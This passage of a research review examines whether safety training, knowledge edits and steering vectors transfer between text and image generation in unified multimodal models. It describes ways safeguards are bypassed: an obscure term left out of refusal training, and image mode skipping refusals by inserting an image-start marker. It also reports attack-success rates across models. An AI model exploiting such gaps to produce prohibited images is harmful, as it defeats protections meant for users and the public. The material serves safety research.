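Shared weights are therefore not enough to make knowledge available in both outputs. But the training only went from a name to a picture and never included stating the same fact in writing. Aerni and colleagues compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a language model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about B. Because nothing in the training connected the two outputs, the experiments don't show that the architecture prevents such a connection.

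Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, tested whether training could create one. They made up 350 facts in seven categories, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey. The captions named the player but never gave the number, which appeared only in the training pictures. The table shows how often three models reproduced the facts. For the last two columns, the researchers gave the models extra training on half of the facts and tested them on the other half.

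| Model | Correct in pictures (%) | Correct in text (%) | Text, after extra training (%) | Text, after extra training and drawing first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4 | 8.9 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0 | 14.6 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1 | 20.0 | 28.6 | 34.9 |

Guessing in text would be correct about 16% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the results without extra training as direct but partial transfer. This overstates the results, since only SenseNova-U1 beat the guessing rate on average, with 70 correct answers compared with about 56 expected from guessing. SenseNova-U1 drew the right number on 88% of the jerseys but never gave it in text.

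The extra training combined ordinary written questions and answers with examples in which the model draws the object, looks at its own picture and then answers. This improved text answers about facts that the extra examples didn't cover. Letting the models draw a picture before answering at test time improved results further, raising accuracy on jersey numbers from zero in all three models to 4% in BAGEL, 36% in GLM-Omni and 20% in SenseNova-U1. The models evidently had some of this knowledge but needed a picture to use it.

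### What the refusal case study can and can't show

A safeguard trained in text could miss a concept that the model represents only visually. This idea motivated the case study in which Janus-Pro refused 89% of requests for pictures of feet, but only 24% when the wording was obscure. The refusal training was fairly thorough for a small experiment. It covered related terms and deliberate misspellings, and the model still accepted every harmless request in the test.

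However, Aerni and colleagues created the gap themselves, by teaching the model the obscure expression and then leaving it out of the refusal training. The result shows that such a gap can defeat a text safeguard, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The refusal rates also varied a lot among the three training runs.

The case study also doesn't isolate the effect of changing the output to an image. A text-only model might learn a code word for a forbidden subject, go through refusal training that never mentions the code word, and then answer requests that use it. Without testing such a model, we can't tell how much of the fall in refusals comes from the separation between images and text, and how much from the difficulty of covering every wording in refusal training.

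In the same experiment, the models trained to refuse could still draw feet in Janus-Pro's standard image mode. These models refuse by writing text instead of an image. In standard mode, the software inserts the marker that opens an image and the model continues from there, so it has no chance to write a refusal.

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with open unified models. The researchers tested 16 language, vision-language and unified models on 2,939 malicious requests. Unified models did not reliably keep the safety training of the language model they were built on, and the open ones were less safe than specialized models, especially when generating images. The researchers attribute part of this to separate image pipelines that make refusal structurally difficult.

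### Do changes made in text reach the picture?

Aerni and colleagues and Li and colleagues mostly tested whether knowledge learned from pictures was available in text. A text safeguard has to transfer the other way, from text to images. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that direction in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* They used knowledge editing, which changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question. For example, they might edit a model to say that apples are blue, then ask it to draw an apple without mentioning the color.

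Their benchmark, UNIKE, has 2,971 edits. About a third change a visible attribute, such as color or size, and the rest change a relation, such as a person's occupation or a building's location. The researchers tried three editing methods on three models. In each model, a language model guides a diffusion transformer that produces the picture. They then used a vision-language model to check whether the picture showed the new fact.

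The table gives the results for the editing method PMET. In the last two columns, the edited model first generated a text description of the subject, which became part of the image prompt.

| Model | New answer in text (%) | New fact in picture (%) | New fact in written reasoning (%) | New fact in picture after reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
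| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |

The 18.5% for BLIP3o-4B was the best overall result for pictures drawn directly. With another method, relation edits in OmniGen2 succeeded about 92% of the time in text, but only 13.2% of the corresponding pictures showed the new fact. The main results don't include unedited models, so a few of the successful pictures may show the new fact by chance.

Not all of this loss comes from the move to pictures. An edit counted as a success in text if the first token of the new answer became the model's most likely next token, which is an easy test to pass. When the researchers asked about an edited attribute in a realistic scene instead of with the original wording, text success fell by roughly 70%, so many edits were tied to a particular phrasing. The model's written reasoning better shows what it can use, and it contained the new fact only about half the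 time.

Even so, the models often stated the new fact in their reasoning but failed to draw it. Ovis-U1 stated it in 53.6% of cases and drew it in 28.3%, while BLIP3o-4B stated it almost as often but drew it in only 19.3%. Some facts are hard to show in a picture. A uniform or a tool can indicate someone's occupation, but authorship is rarely visible. The facts were the same for all three models, though, so this difficulty can't explain why reasoning added 18.6 points in Ovis-U1 and less than one point in BLIP3o-4B.

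Gao and colleagues looked for the explanation in the vectors that the language model passes to the image generator. They measured how far an edit moved these vectors with

offset = 1 − cos(a, b)

where a is the average vector from the edited model and b is the one from the original model. In Ovis-U1, the edit alone produced an offset of 0.018, equivalent to an angle of about 11 degrees. Adding the written reasoning raised it to 0.154, or about 32 degrees. The offset rose from 0.018 to 0.092 in OmniGen2 and from 0.031 to 0.064 in BLIP3o-4B.

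The models' designs may explain these differences. Ovis-U1 sends its text vectors through a fixed layer that reduces their number of dimensions, which may filter out the small changes caused by an edit. But it passes on the whole text, so a fact the model has written down can still reach the image generator. BLIP3o-4B compresses the text into a fixed number of tokens, which may limit how much the reasoning helps.

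The offsets are weaker evidence than the pictures, because adding any text to a prompt would move the vectors. A comparison with reasoning written by the unedited model would show how much of the movement came from the new fact. Some transfer from text to pictures is possible, since Zeng and colleagues influenced pictures with steering vectors computed from text. However, they added those vectors directly to the image tokens, while an edit has to affect the image tokens through the model's normal processing.

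Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to transfer poorly between text and images. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added or changed facts by training on either text answers or image generation, and found that training one often had little effect on the other. They also wrote 646 questions that a model could answer with either words or a picture. On questions of world knowledge, BAGEL got 88.2% right in text and 58.5% in pictures. UniWorld-V1 scored about 93% in both, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

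How many weights text and image generation share may also matter. According to *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026), training a unified model for one modality disrupts the other less when the model has more separate weights for each. The same separation could also stop a text safeguard from spreading to images, so such a model may need its own safety training for images. The point about safeguards is an inference from the paper's experiments, which covered personalized image generation and visual understanding but not refusal.

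None of these knowledge experiments tests a safeguard directly. UNIKE's edits change one fact at a time in a few middle layers, while refusal training teaches a general response to many requests and might spread more widely. Tests of complete systems better measure how safe the images are in practice, although they reveal less about the cause.

### Safety across seven kinds of task

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 6,802 cases covering seven combinations of input and output. Four produce images: drawing from a written prompt, editing a picture, combining two pictures, and editing a picture over several turns. The other three produce text in response to a written prompt, an image of a written request, or a picture with a question. Three AI judges rated each output, and their combined scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings.

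The table shows attack success for the 12 systems that Lee and colleagues tested on both kinds of output. A dash means the model doesn't support the task.

| Model | Draw from text (%) | Edit image (%) | Combine images (%) | Edit over several turns (%) | Text from text (%) | Text from written image (%) | Text from picture and question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
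| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 54.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| Show-o | 60.6 | – | – | – | 15.5 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Show-o2 | 65.8 | – | – | – | 54.1 | 13.2 | 39.9 |
| BLIP3-o | 61.6 | – | – | – | 47.7 | 47.5 | 44.7 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 44.3 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| SEED-X | 57.8 | 44.4 | – | 23.0 | 45.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
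| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | – | – | – | 50.3 | 22.6 | 36.3 |
| UniPic2.0 | 65.3 | 54.9 | – | 42.7 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 44.2 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 36.0 | 49.8 | 47.2 | 43.3 |

Among the models with results for all seven tasks, GPT-5 has the largest relative gap between images and text, with average attack success rates of 30.4% for images and 8.1% for text. The average is higher for images in nine of the 12 systems, all except Nexus-GEN, OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1. Those three have fairly low attack success rates on combining images or on editing over several turns, which lowers their image averages. On tasks that start from a written prompt, images are less safe than text in every system except Nexus-GEN, where the two rates are almost equal.

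Lee and colleagues suspect that open models look safer on the more complex image tasks because they often fail to follow the instructions. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports a similar effect in simpler image generation. Generators with poor language understanding produced more distorted pictures, and a safety classifier passed 99.4% of the distorted pictures made from unsafe prompts. The distortion was nearly as common when harmless words replaced the unsafe ones, so it wasn't a safeguard. A model can therefore score as less safe on these tests just by getting better at drawing what users ask for.

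The same caution applies to text. Show-o's attack success on text is very low, probably because it couldn't produce useful harmful answers, since none of the open models showed any sign of refusing. With its successor, Show-o2, which uses a more capable language model, attack success rose from 15.5% to 54.1% for text from a written prompt, but only from 60.6% to 65.8% for images.

The comparison between images and text is also less controlled than the comparisons among image tasks. Lee and colleagues adapted 781 harmful scenarios to all four image tasks and a separate set of 1,226 to all three text tasks. The text set includes subjects that the image set doesn't cover, such as cybersecurity and economic harm. Some of the difference between images and text could therefore come from the subjects or, for Gemini, from the models, because the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini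 2.5 Flash Image for images.

### Does the model refuse, or does a filter block the request?

Lee and colleagues sorted refusals by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 into model-level refusals, where the model writes that it won't help, and system-level refusals, where the user gets an error or no output. On text tasks, GPT-5's refusals were mostly model-level, while Gemini's were mostly system-level. On image tasks, every refusal by either model was system-level.

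This suggests that image safety in these two systems, both released in 2025, depended heavily on filters around the model. Lee and colleagues offer the same explanation, although outside testers can't see whether a filter checked the prompt, the finished picture or both. If they are right, GPT-5's lower attack success rate on images is little evidence that its text safety training carried over to pictures. The filtering would also make GPT-5 hard to compare with the open models, which the researchers ran without any working filter.

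A unified model could in principle use its image understanding to filter the images it generates. Lee and colleagues asked the models whether their own outputs were unsafe and compared their answers with the external judges'. For most of the models, the answers matched the judges' only around 60% of the time, which is too low for a reliable filter.

### Planning in text before drawing

Written reasoning helped some edited facts appear in the generated images in UNIKE, so it might also help safety training carry over to images. In *Unsafe by Reciprocity*, Wang and Huang (2026) compared images that BAGEL and Janus-Pro generated directly from 2,215 prompts related to sexual content with images the models generated after first planning the picture in words. Three automatic detectors checked the results on three sets of prompts, giving nine measures per model.

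In Janus-Pro, planning lowered the rate of unsafe pictures on all nine measures. For the most explicit prompts, the rate fell from 70.7% to 47.8% according to a nudity detector, and from 97.4% to 81.0% according to a vision-language model. In BAGEL, planning lowered the rate on five measures and raised it on four. On the same explicit prompts, the rate fell from 95.3% to 88.7% according to the vision-language model but rose from 77.0% to 78.9% according to the nudity detector.

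Wang and Huang read the plans, which tended to describe the scene in more neutral terms. They suggest that planning activates safety constraints on the language side, which would be a limited form of coverage transfer. The models may instead have paraphrased the prompts more blandly without recognizing them as harmful, and the unsafe rates don't show which explanation is right. The protection was weak in either case, since the vision-language model still judged at least 64% of each model's pictures unsafe for every set of prompts when the models planned first.

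## Can one steering vector control both text and image generation?

Steering can act directly on the tokens that become the picture, unlike text training or a text edit. Zeng and colleagues tested whether a vector computed from sentences works on these image tokens, and whether a vector computed from pictures changes what the same model writes. This is a strict test of vector transfer because they used no fitted map and no examples from the target modality.

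### Building the vectors

The three models in the study, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, are autoregressive and have between 7 and 34 billion parameters. Each uses the same weights for text and images, and they differ mainly in how they turn images into tokens. UniAR's image tokens come from a vision encoder aligned with language, while Emu3.5 and Liquid use tokenizers trained to reconstruct pixels.

Zeng and colleagues chose eight concepts, each with two opposite poles, such as happy and sad for emotion or near and far for depth. For the text vectors, they wrote 100 pairs of short sentences for each concept. The sentences in a pair differ only in the final word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". For the image vectors, they generated 100 neutral scenes for each concept and used an editing model to shift each scene toward each pole, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. They inspected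 every image pair and redid the few failures.

The steering vector is the average difference within the pairs:

v = (1/100) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two members of a pair. The researchers scaled v to length 1 and added αv to every token the model generated. For text output, they also steered the prompt words that named the subject. They did this at early, middle and late groups of neighboring layers, adding each vector at the layers it came from.

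### Measuring recovery

A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared the steered and unsteered outputs for each prompt, shown in random order, and decided which showed more of one pole or called a tie. The pole it was asked about was chosen at random, so it couldn't score well just by picking whichever output looked odd. The concept rate is the share of correct choices over 20 prompts.

Plotting this rate against steering strength gives a curve, and the area under it, scaled to run from 0 to 1, summarizes how well a vector steers. Recovery for images is

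recovery = area for the text vector on images / area for the image vector on images

and recovery for text swaps the two modalities. Suppose that at five increasing strengths an image vector has concept rates of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, while a text vector has 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. If we treat the area as a simple average, the image vector scores 0.76, the text vector scores 0.60, and recovery is 0.79.

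The two vectors can be applied at different strengths. Zeng and colleagues extended each vector's range just past the point where outputs began to break down. In Emu3.5, they steered images with text vectors at strengths up to 5, but with image vectors only up to 1.5. Recovery therefore compares how much control each vector offers before it ruins the output, rather than the vectors' effects at the same strength.

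### Results in the three models

The table shows average recovery for each group of layers.

| Model | Text vectors on images: early | Middle | Late | Image vectors on text: early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Liquid | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

Vectors transferred in both directions, but text vectors did so more reliably, working at every depth in all three models. Image vectors steered text well in UniAR, but in Emu3.5 and Liquid they worked nearly as well as the native text vectors only at late layers.

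UniAR's middle-layer figures, 0.84 for images and 0.74 for text, understate the gap between the two because they cover different sets of concepts. The image figure includes left and right, where steering failed almost completely. The text figure excludes that concept because even the native text vector barely steered it. Without left and right, the image figure would be about 0.95.

Text vectors steered images best in UniAR, even though recovery was above 1 only in Emu3.5 and Liquid. At middle layers, the average area for native image vectors was 0.83 in UniAR, 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. Multiplying these by recovery gives text vector areas of 0.70, 0.54 and 0.55, respectively. These products are approximate because an average of ratios isn't the ratio of the averages.

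Some of the native image vectors were also unstable. Zeng and colleagues computed each vector from random halves of its pairs. The two halves gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91, except for the image vectors for emotion and for left and right in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where the similarity was between 0.45 and 0.84.

UniAR may be an unusually favorable case. Zeng and colleagues first tried the older models Janus and UniToken, which worked for a few concepts but produced distorted images. They moved to UniAR after quick tests gave promising results, even for concepts that had failed before. UniAR's high recovery shows that this kind of transfer is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common such transfer is among unified models.

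### An earlier, more lopsided result

Wang and Li (2026), in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?*, had found a much stronger asymmetry. According to Zeng and colleagues, text vectors in that study transferred well to image generation, but image vectors did not steer text well.

Any of three differences in study design could explain why Wang and Li saw less transfer into text. They mainly studied BAGEL, which Zeng and colleagues left out because of its separate weights. They built both kinds of vector from text inputs, so their image vectors didn't come from pairs of pictures. They also scored short answers to closed questions, which leave little room for a shift in tone or detail.

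In both studies, transfer worked better for images than for text. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, recovery averaged 1.04 for images and 0.68 for text across models, layers and concepts.

### Which concepts transfer

The next table gives recovery for each concept, averaged over models and layers, and compares the text and image vectors in UniAR's middle layers.

| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text | UniAR: cosine similarity | UniAR: text vector on images |
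|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.05 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 1.29 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.73 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Color | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Emotion transferred most evenly, while size transferred almost entirely from text to images. Left and right failed nearly everywhere, which Zeng and colleagues had expected because image generators and vision-language models handle spatial relations poorly. The method may add to the difficulty because it applies the same change to every image token, while moving an object from left to right requires opposite changes on the two sides of the picture. Still, UniAR's native image vector steered left and right moderately well, so the method doesn't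 rule it out.

The failure serves as an informal control. The main comparison has no random direction, and a vector that changed images at random would sometimes win the judge's vote by luck. But the text vector for left and right scored close to zero, even though it had the same length as the others and was added to the same tokens. Strong steering therefore doesn't automatically earn a high score, although a random change may be more likely to make a scene look dirty or chaotic than to move its subject.

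### Similar directions in separate regions

In UniAR, the vectors for happy and sad point in fairly similar directions whether they come from text or images. However, the average activation for happy pictures is about 53 times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences.

A two-dimensional example shows how text and images can be far apart and still share a steering direction. Happy and sad sentences are at (2, 10) and (0, 10), and happy and sad pictures are at (2, −10) and (0, −10). The happy picture is 2 units from the sad picture and 20 from the happy sentence. But subtracting sad from happy gives the vector (2, 0) in both modalities, because the subtraction cancels the offset between text and images.

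Vectors with more similar directions tended to transfer better, but the correlation was weak. Across all the models, with left and right excluded, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and recovery was 0.38. For text vectors applied to images, it was 0.76 in UniAR, −0.27 in Emu3.5 and −0.12 in Liquid. Zeng and colleagues point out that the correlation appeared where native steering was strongest and the recovery ratio therefore most reliable. The evidence is also weaker than 63 data points would suggest, because they come from seven concepts, each measured at three depths in three models.

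A text vector can steer image generation without having a high cosine similarity to the image vector for the same concept. In UniAR, the text and image vectors are perpendicular for size and nearly perpendicular for depth, yet the text vectors achieve 73% and 85% of the native effect on images, respectively. The later layers may respond to more than one direction for the same concept.

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found low similarity alongside strong steering, in models that read images but answer only in text. They computed vectors for six basic emotions from short stories, photographs of faces, and synthetic portraits and scenes. For each emotion, they took the average activation, subtracted the average over all six emotions, and removed the main directions along which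 neutral examples vary. Text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31 in Qwen3-VL, InternVL 3.5 and Ministral 3.

The researchers then added the vectors at every image token while the models processed images of new faces. In Qwen3-VL, image vectors raised the log-probability of the added emotion by 4.96, making it about 140 times as likely, and lowered that of the other five by 1.43 on average. Text vectors had similar effects in all three models, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. On another set of faces, steering changed the emotion Qwen3-VL named for 47% of them, but the gender for only 2%.

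Xing and colleagues suggest that the relationships among emotions match across modalities better than the individual vectors do. They fitted a rotation that lined up five text vectors with their image counterparts, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image sources, the sixth pair's cosine similarity was between 0.29 and 0.53, above what shuffled labels would give. For the fourth, the real-face collection RAF-DB, it was only 0.08 to 0.21.

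These models answer in words, so a text vector might add the idea of "anger" to the answer without changing how the model interprets the face. The models then described facial features that fit the added emotion, but they could have invented those to match. Zeng and colleagues' pictures are better evidence, since a vector has to change the face itself to make it look happier.

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2026) use steering vectors derived from text to make models better at understanding images.

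### Can we trust the judge and the outputs?

Zeng and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with human ratings on 320 pairs of outputs, each reviewed by three people. The judge's agreement with the majority was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high enough to support conclusions about large differences between vectors, but small differences in recovery may not be reliable.

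For images, they also used a measure that needs no language model. They edited each unsteered picture toward both poles and measured how far the steered picture was from each edit, using a learned measure of visual similarity. If d₊ and d₋ are the distances to the positive and negative edits, the score is

100 × d₋ / (d₊ + d₋)

A picture at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 scores 60, and one equally far from both scores 50. UniAR's scores moved clearly in the intended direction for most concepts. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, they moved by only a few points, mainly for color and age. The judge had found changes in many of these pictures, but the changes were apparently quite small.

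Steering degrades text more than images. Text steering was most effective at about 40% of the maximum strength, but fluency had already dropped to about three quarters of its normal level, and the text became incoherent at higher strengths. At 60% of the maximum strength, images kept about 90% of their normal coherence, and the concept rate was above 90% of its peak. The judge's instructions allowed broken or repetitive outputs to count as showing the concept, so recovery includes some outputs that are unusable.

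### Vectors carry associations

Zeng and colleagues also tried concepts that belong mainly to one modality. A vector for formal versus colloquial language, computed from sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go", added suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry to UniAR's pictures. A vector for low image resolution made UniAR's written descriptions vague and shortened them from about 65 words to 36. They mentioned blurry views and included remarks such as "I'm not sure what I'm doing". With other vectors of the same size, including random ones, descriptions were 57 to 73 words long.

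Associations like these show that a direction can keep some of its meaning in a new modality, but they also make its side effects hard to predict. A vector for French versus English, computed from translated sentences, gave houses mansard roofs but also made people look more feminine, an effect the sentence pairs were not meant to produce.

### Would a safety vector transfer the same way?

Zeng and colleagues write that a steering intervention that makes a model safer "should automatically transfer to visual capabilities", but their experiments don't show this because they didn't steer refusal or harm. Other attempts to transfer control from text to images have been less successful, including the knowledge edits in UNIKE and the text-trained refusals in the modal aphasia study.

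A refusal direction may be poorly suited to controlling both text and image generation. Happiness and size are visible in a picture, but refusal is something a model does in response to a request, usually in words. Once a unified model starts producing image tokens, it isn't clear what steering it toward refusal would make it draw. A direction for content, such as violent versus peaceful scenes, has a more obvious visual counterpart. The nearest concept in the study is peaceful versus chaotic, for which UniAR's text vector recovered 81% of the native effect on images at early layers, 77% at middle layers and 46% at late layers.

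The prompts were also easier to steer than those in a safety test would be. Zeng and colleagues wrote neutral prompts, so the vector only had to supply details the prompts left open, whereas a harmful request usually states what it wants. In the French experiment, scenes that the prompt explicitly placed in East Asia stayed East Asian at every steering strength. A vector toward peaceful scenes might likewise fail when the prompt asks for violence, which is when a safeguard needs to work.

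Even if a steering vector transfers from text to images, it may need a separately calibrated strength for each, because a strength that noticeably changes the text could destroy the image. In UniAR, the tested strengths went up to 100 for text but only 15 for text vectors applied to images. In Liquid, the corresponding maximums were 25 and 1.5.

Some evidence suggests that more value-laden directions can transfer from text to image generation. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) trained a linear model on activations from text prompts naming US lawmakers to predict their political positions, as estimated from their votes. This gave a liberal–conservative direction. Adding it to the language backbone of Janus-Pro during image generation changed the people, style and story in the images. The same approach worked unevenly on simulated votes in text-only models,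 which Zhang attributes to safety training. If so, safety training might especially affect how well a harm direction steers.

A proper safety test would use two text vectors in a model such as UniAR, one for refusal and one for a specific kind of harmful content. Researchers would add each vector to the image tokens for explicit harmful prompts and for harmless prompts on the same subjects. They would compare the results with those from a native image vector and from random directions of the same length, using separate prompts to choose the strength of each. The score should be the share of pictures that people and automatic detectors consider unsafe, because a picture can look less violent than the original and still be unacceptable. The test should also check image quality and whether the harmless pictures still match their prompts, because a vector could lower the unsafe share just by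 breaking the generator.

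## Can a safety direction from a language model control a separate image or video generator?

Most image and video generators are separate from any language model, so researchers can't copy a text vector into them unchanged, the way they can within a unified model. They can instead refit the steering method on the generator (method transfer) or compute a direction in a language model and convert it for the generator (vector transfer).

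The safety directions for generators point from unsafe content to safe content, rather than from answering to refusing. A generator steered along one should draw a clothed person when the prompt asks for a naked one. This avoids having to define what a refusal would look like in a picture.

### One recipe, fitted separately

Rodríguez and colleagues call their method Activation Transport. It treats each number in an activation separately. To make toxic text less toxic, it records the number's values on toxic sentences and on non-toxic ones, sorts both lists, and pairs the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. It then fits a straight line through the pairs:

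T(a) = ωa + β

The slope ω scales the spread of the values, and β shifts them. Adding a fixed vector is the special case where ω = 1.

Suppose the toxic values are 0, 4 and 8 and the non-toxic ones are 9, 10 and 11. The averages differ by 6, so a fixed shift adds 6 to each toxic value and gives 6, 10 and 14. The new average matches the non-toxic average, but two of the three values fall outside the non-toxic range. The fitted line has ω = 0.25 and β = 9, which gives 9, 10 and 11.

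The strength λ blends the old value a with the new value T(a) as (1 − λ)a + λT(a), so it has a natural maximum of 1. The strength of a fixed vector has no such limit, and researchers usually have to search for a good setting. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps layer by layer, with the earlier maps applied, so that each map accounts for the changes before it.

In language models, the method cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.6% in Gemma 2 and from 5.8% to 1.4% in Llama 3. A version that only shifted the values did equally well, so the slope contributed almost nothing. The slope mattered more for making a model write about a chosen concept, where the full method worked best at λ = 1 while the shift-only version needed a strength of about 2.5.

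For images, the researchers fitted new maps inside the denoisers of Stable Diffusion XL and Flux1-Schnell, using 2,048 captions with and without words that describe a style. Applying the maps at full strength raised the share of Stable Diffusion XL pictures that a classifier recognized as having the style from about 12% to 95%. The pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. The method also helped with a known weakness of image generators, which often draw an object, such as a pink elephant, when the prompt says it is absent.

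Other methods from language models worked less well on images. AurA, the neuron-dampening method that Wang and colleagues adapted for LLaVA, produced noisy images. A method that takes its vector from a linear classifier could control style but couldn't remove objects without losing the rest of the scene. The later *LinEAS* (2025) fitted style changes in a one-step image generator from only 32 examples of each kind.

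A method that can control style may not work for safety. In *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested Activation Transport on unsafe prompts with Infinity, an autoregressive image generator. Attack success fell from 31.7% to zero, but CLIP similarity on harmless prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.07, and the pictures were little more than noise. A plain difference-of-means vector reduced attack success to 12.2% and kept CLIP similarity at 0.32. Activation Transport, the more flexible method, was therefore much worse in this test, although the researchers had a competing method.

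### Carrying a direction into a generator

Poppi and colleagues used vector transfer, in four steps:

1. They computed a direction in a language model from 1,000 pairs of prompts that Chrabąszcz and colleagues had published. The prompts in a pair describe nearly the same scene, but one contains an unsafe detail. For each prompt, they averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens. They then subtracted the unsafe average from the safe one and took the mean over the pairs.
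2. They ran 27,000 harmless captions and encyclopedia passages through both the language model and the generator's text encoder, and fitted a map from the first set of activations to the second.
3. They passed the safety direction through the map and rescaled it.
4. They added the result, multiplied by a strength α, to every token's activation in the text encoder.

The paper tried three kinds of map between the two models. An orthogonal map can only rotate or reflect, so it preserves lengths and angles as far as the two models' dimensions allow. Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalizes large weights. The third was a small neural network with one hidden layer.

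Rescaling is necessary because a map fitted on harmless text may shrink or stretch the safety direction arbitrarily. Poppi and colleagues set the new vector's length to

‖v_target‖ = β‖v_source‖

where β is the median length of the harmless activations in the text encoder divided by the median length in the language model, after subtracting each model's average. If those medians are 10 and 50, β is 0.2, and a source vector of length 8 becomes a target vector of length 1.6. Without this step, steering was consistently weaker on Flux1-Schnell.

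On Flux1-Schnell, with Llama 3.1 as the source, the small network lowered attack success from 0.307 to 0.114, ridge regression lowered it to 0.110, and the orthogonal map lowered it to 0.038. The generator's native direction lowered it to 0.085, so the transferred directions did about as well without any unsafe data from the generator. A developer would probably still need unsafe prompts to check that the chosen strength was high enough.

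### How much depends on the direction?

Dividing each direction's reduction in attack success by the native direction's reduction makes the generators easier to compare. For ridge regression on Flux1-Schnell, this ratio is (0.307 − 0.110) / (0.307 − 0.085), or 89%. The table gives the ratio for all four image generators, using directions transferred from Llama 3.1.

| Direction | Flux1-Schnell (%) | Flux1-Dev (%) | Qwen-Image (%) | Z-Image-Turbo (%) |
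|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | −7 | 73 | 62 |
| Names of harm categories | 71 | 56 | −10 | 10 |
| Transferred, ridge | 89 | 85 | 96 | 93 |
| Transferred, small network | 87 | 85 | 90 | 86 |
| Transferred, orthogonal | 121 | 132 | 134 | 142 |

The two Flux models give the clearest support for transfer, because a random vector had little or no effect on them. On Z-Image-Turbo, as on Qwen-Image, a random vector achieved most of the native reduction. Ridge regression also noticeably damaged the pictures on Z-Image-Turbo, which it did not do on Qwen-Image. It lowered CLIP similarity from 0.319 to 0.287, while the random vector lowered it to 0.274. Some of the apparent 93% on Z-Image-Turbo is therefore probably due to general disturbance rather than transfer.

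The random results also change with the prompts. On 1,000 prompts from a second benchmark, MMA-Diffusion, the random vector's share was 29% on Qwen-Image and 33% on Flux1-Schnell, but 74% on Z-Image-Turbo. Ridge regression ranged only from 90% to 99% across all four generators. Poppi and colleagues give one random result per generator on each benchmark. Repeating the test with many random vectors would show how much these shares depend on chance.

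The second row of the table comes from a simple alternative that needs no language model. Poppi and colleagues joined the names of six categories of harm into one string, ran it through the generator's own text encoder and used the result as the steering vector. On Flux1-Schnell this achieved 71% of the native reduction, which means that much of the benefit on that model did not require transfer. The same method had almost no effect on Z-Image-Turbo and made Qwen-Image slightly less safe, whereas the transferred direction worked on all four generators.

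The orthogonal map's very low attack success rates often came with worse images. On Z-Image-Turbo, it reduced attack success to 0.002, but FID rose from 31.7 to 73.5, and CLIP similarity was lower than with the random vector. On Flux1-Schnell, however, the map scored slightly better than the native direction on both quality measures, though it did worse than ridge regression on the second benchmark.

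Rescaling gives the vectors from all three maps the same length, so the orthogonal map's stronger effect must come from its vector's direction. Ridge regression tends to shrink the parts of a vector that harmless text doesn't help to predict. An orthogonal map can't shrink them, so more of its vector may push the text encoder toward activations that ordinary prompts rarely produce. That would explain the strong suppression and the damage, but Poppi and colleagues didn't test it.

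### Two readers of text

Poppi and colleagues present their results as evidence that generative models share safety representations across modalities, but the steering acts only on the text encoder. This encoder is the text-only model T5-XXL in the Flux generators and a Qwen model in the other two. The vector therefore transfers between two models that process text, and the denoiser generates from the altered encoding much as it would from a milder prompt.

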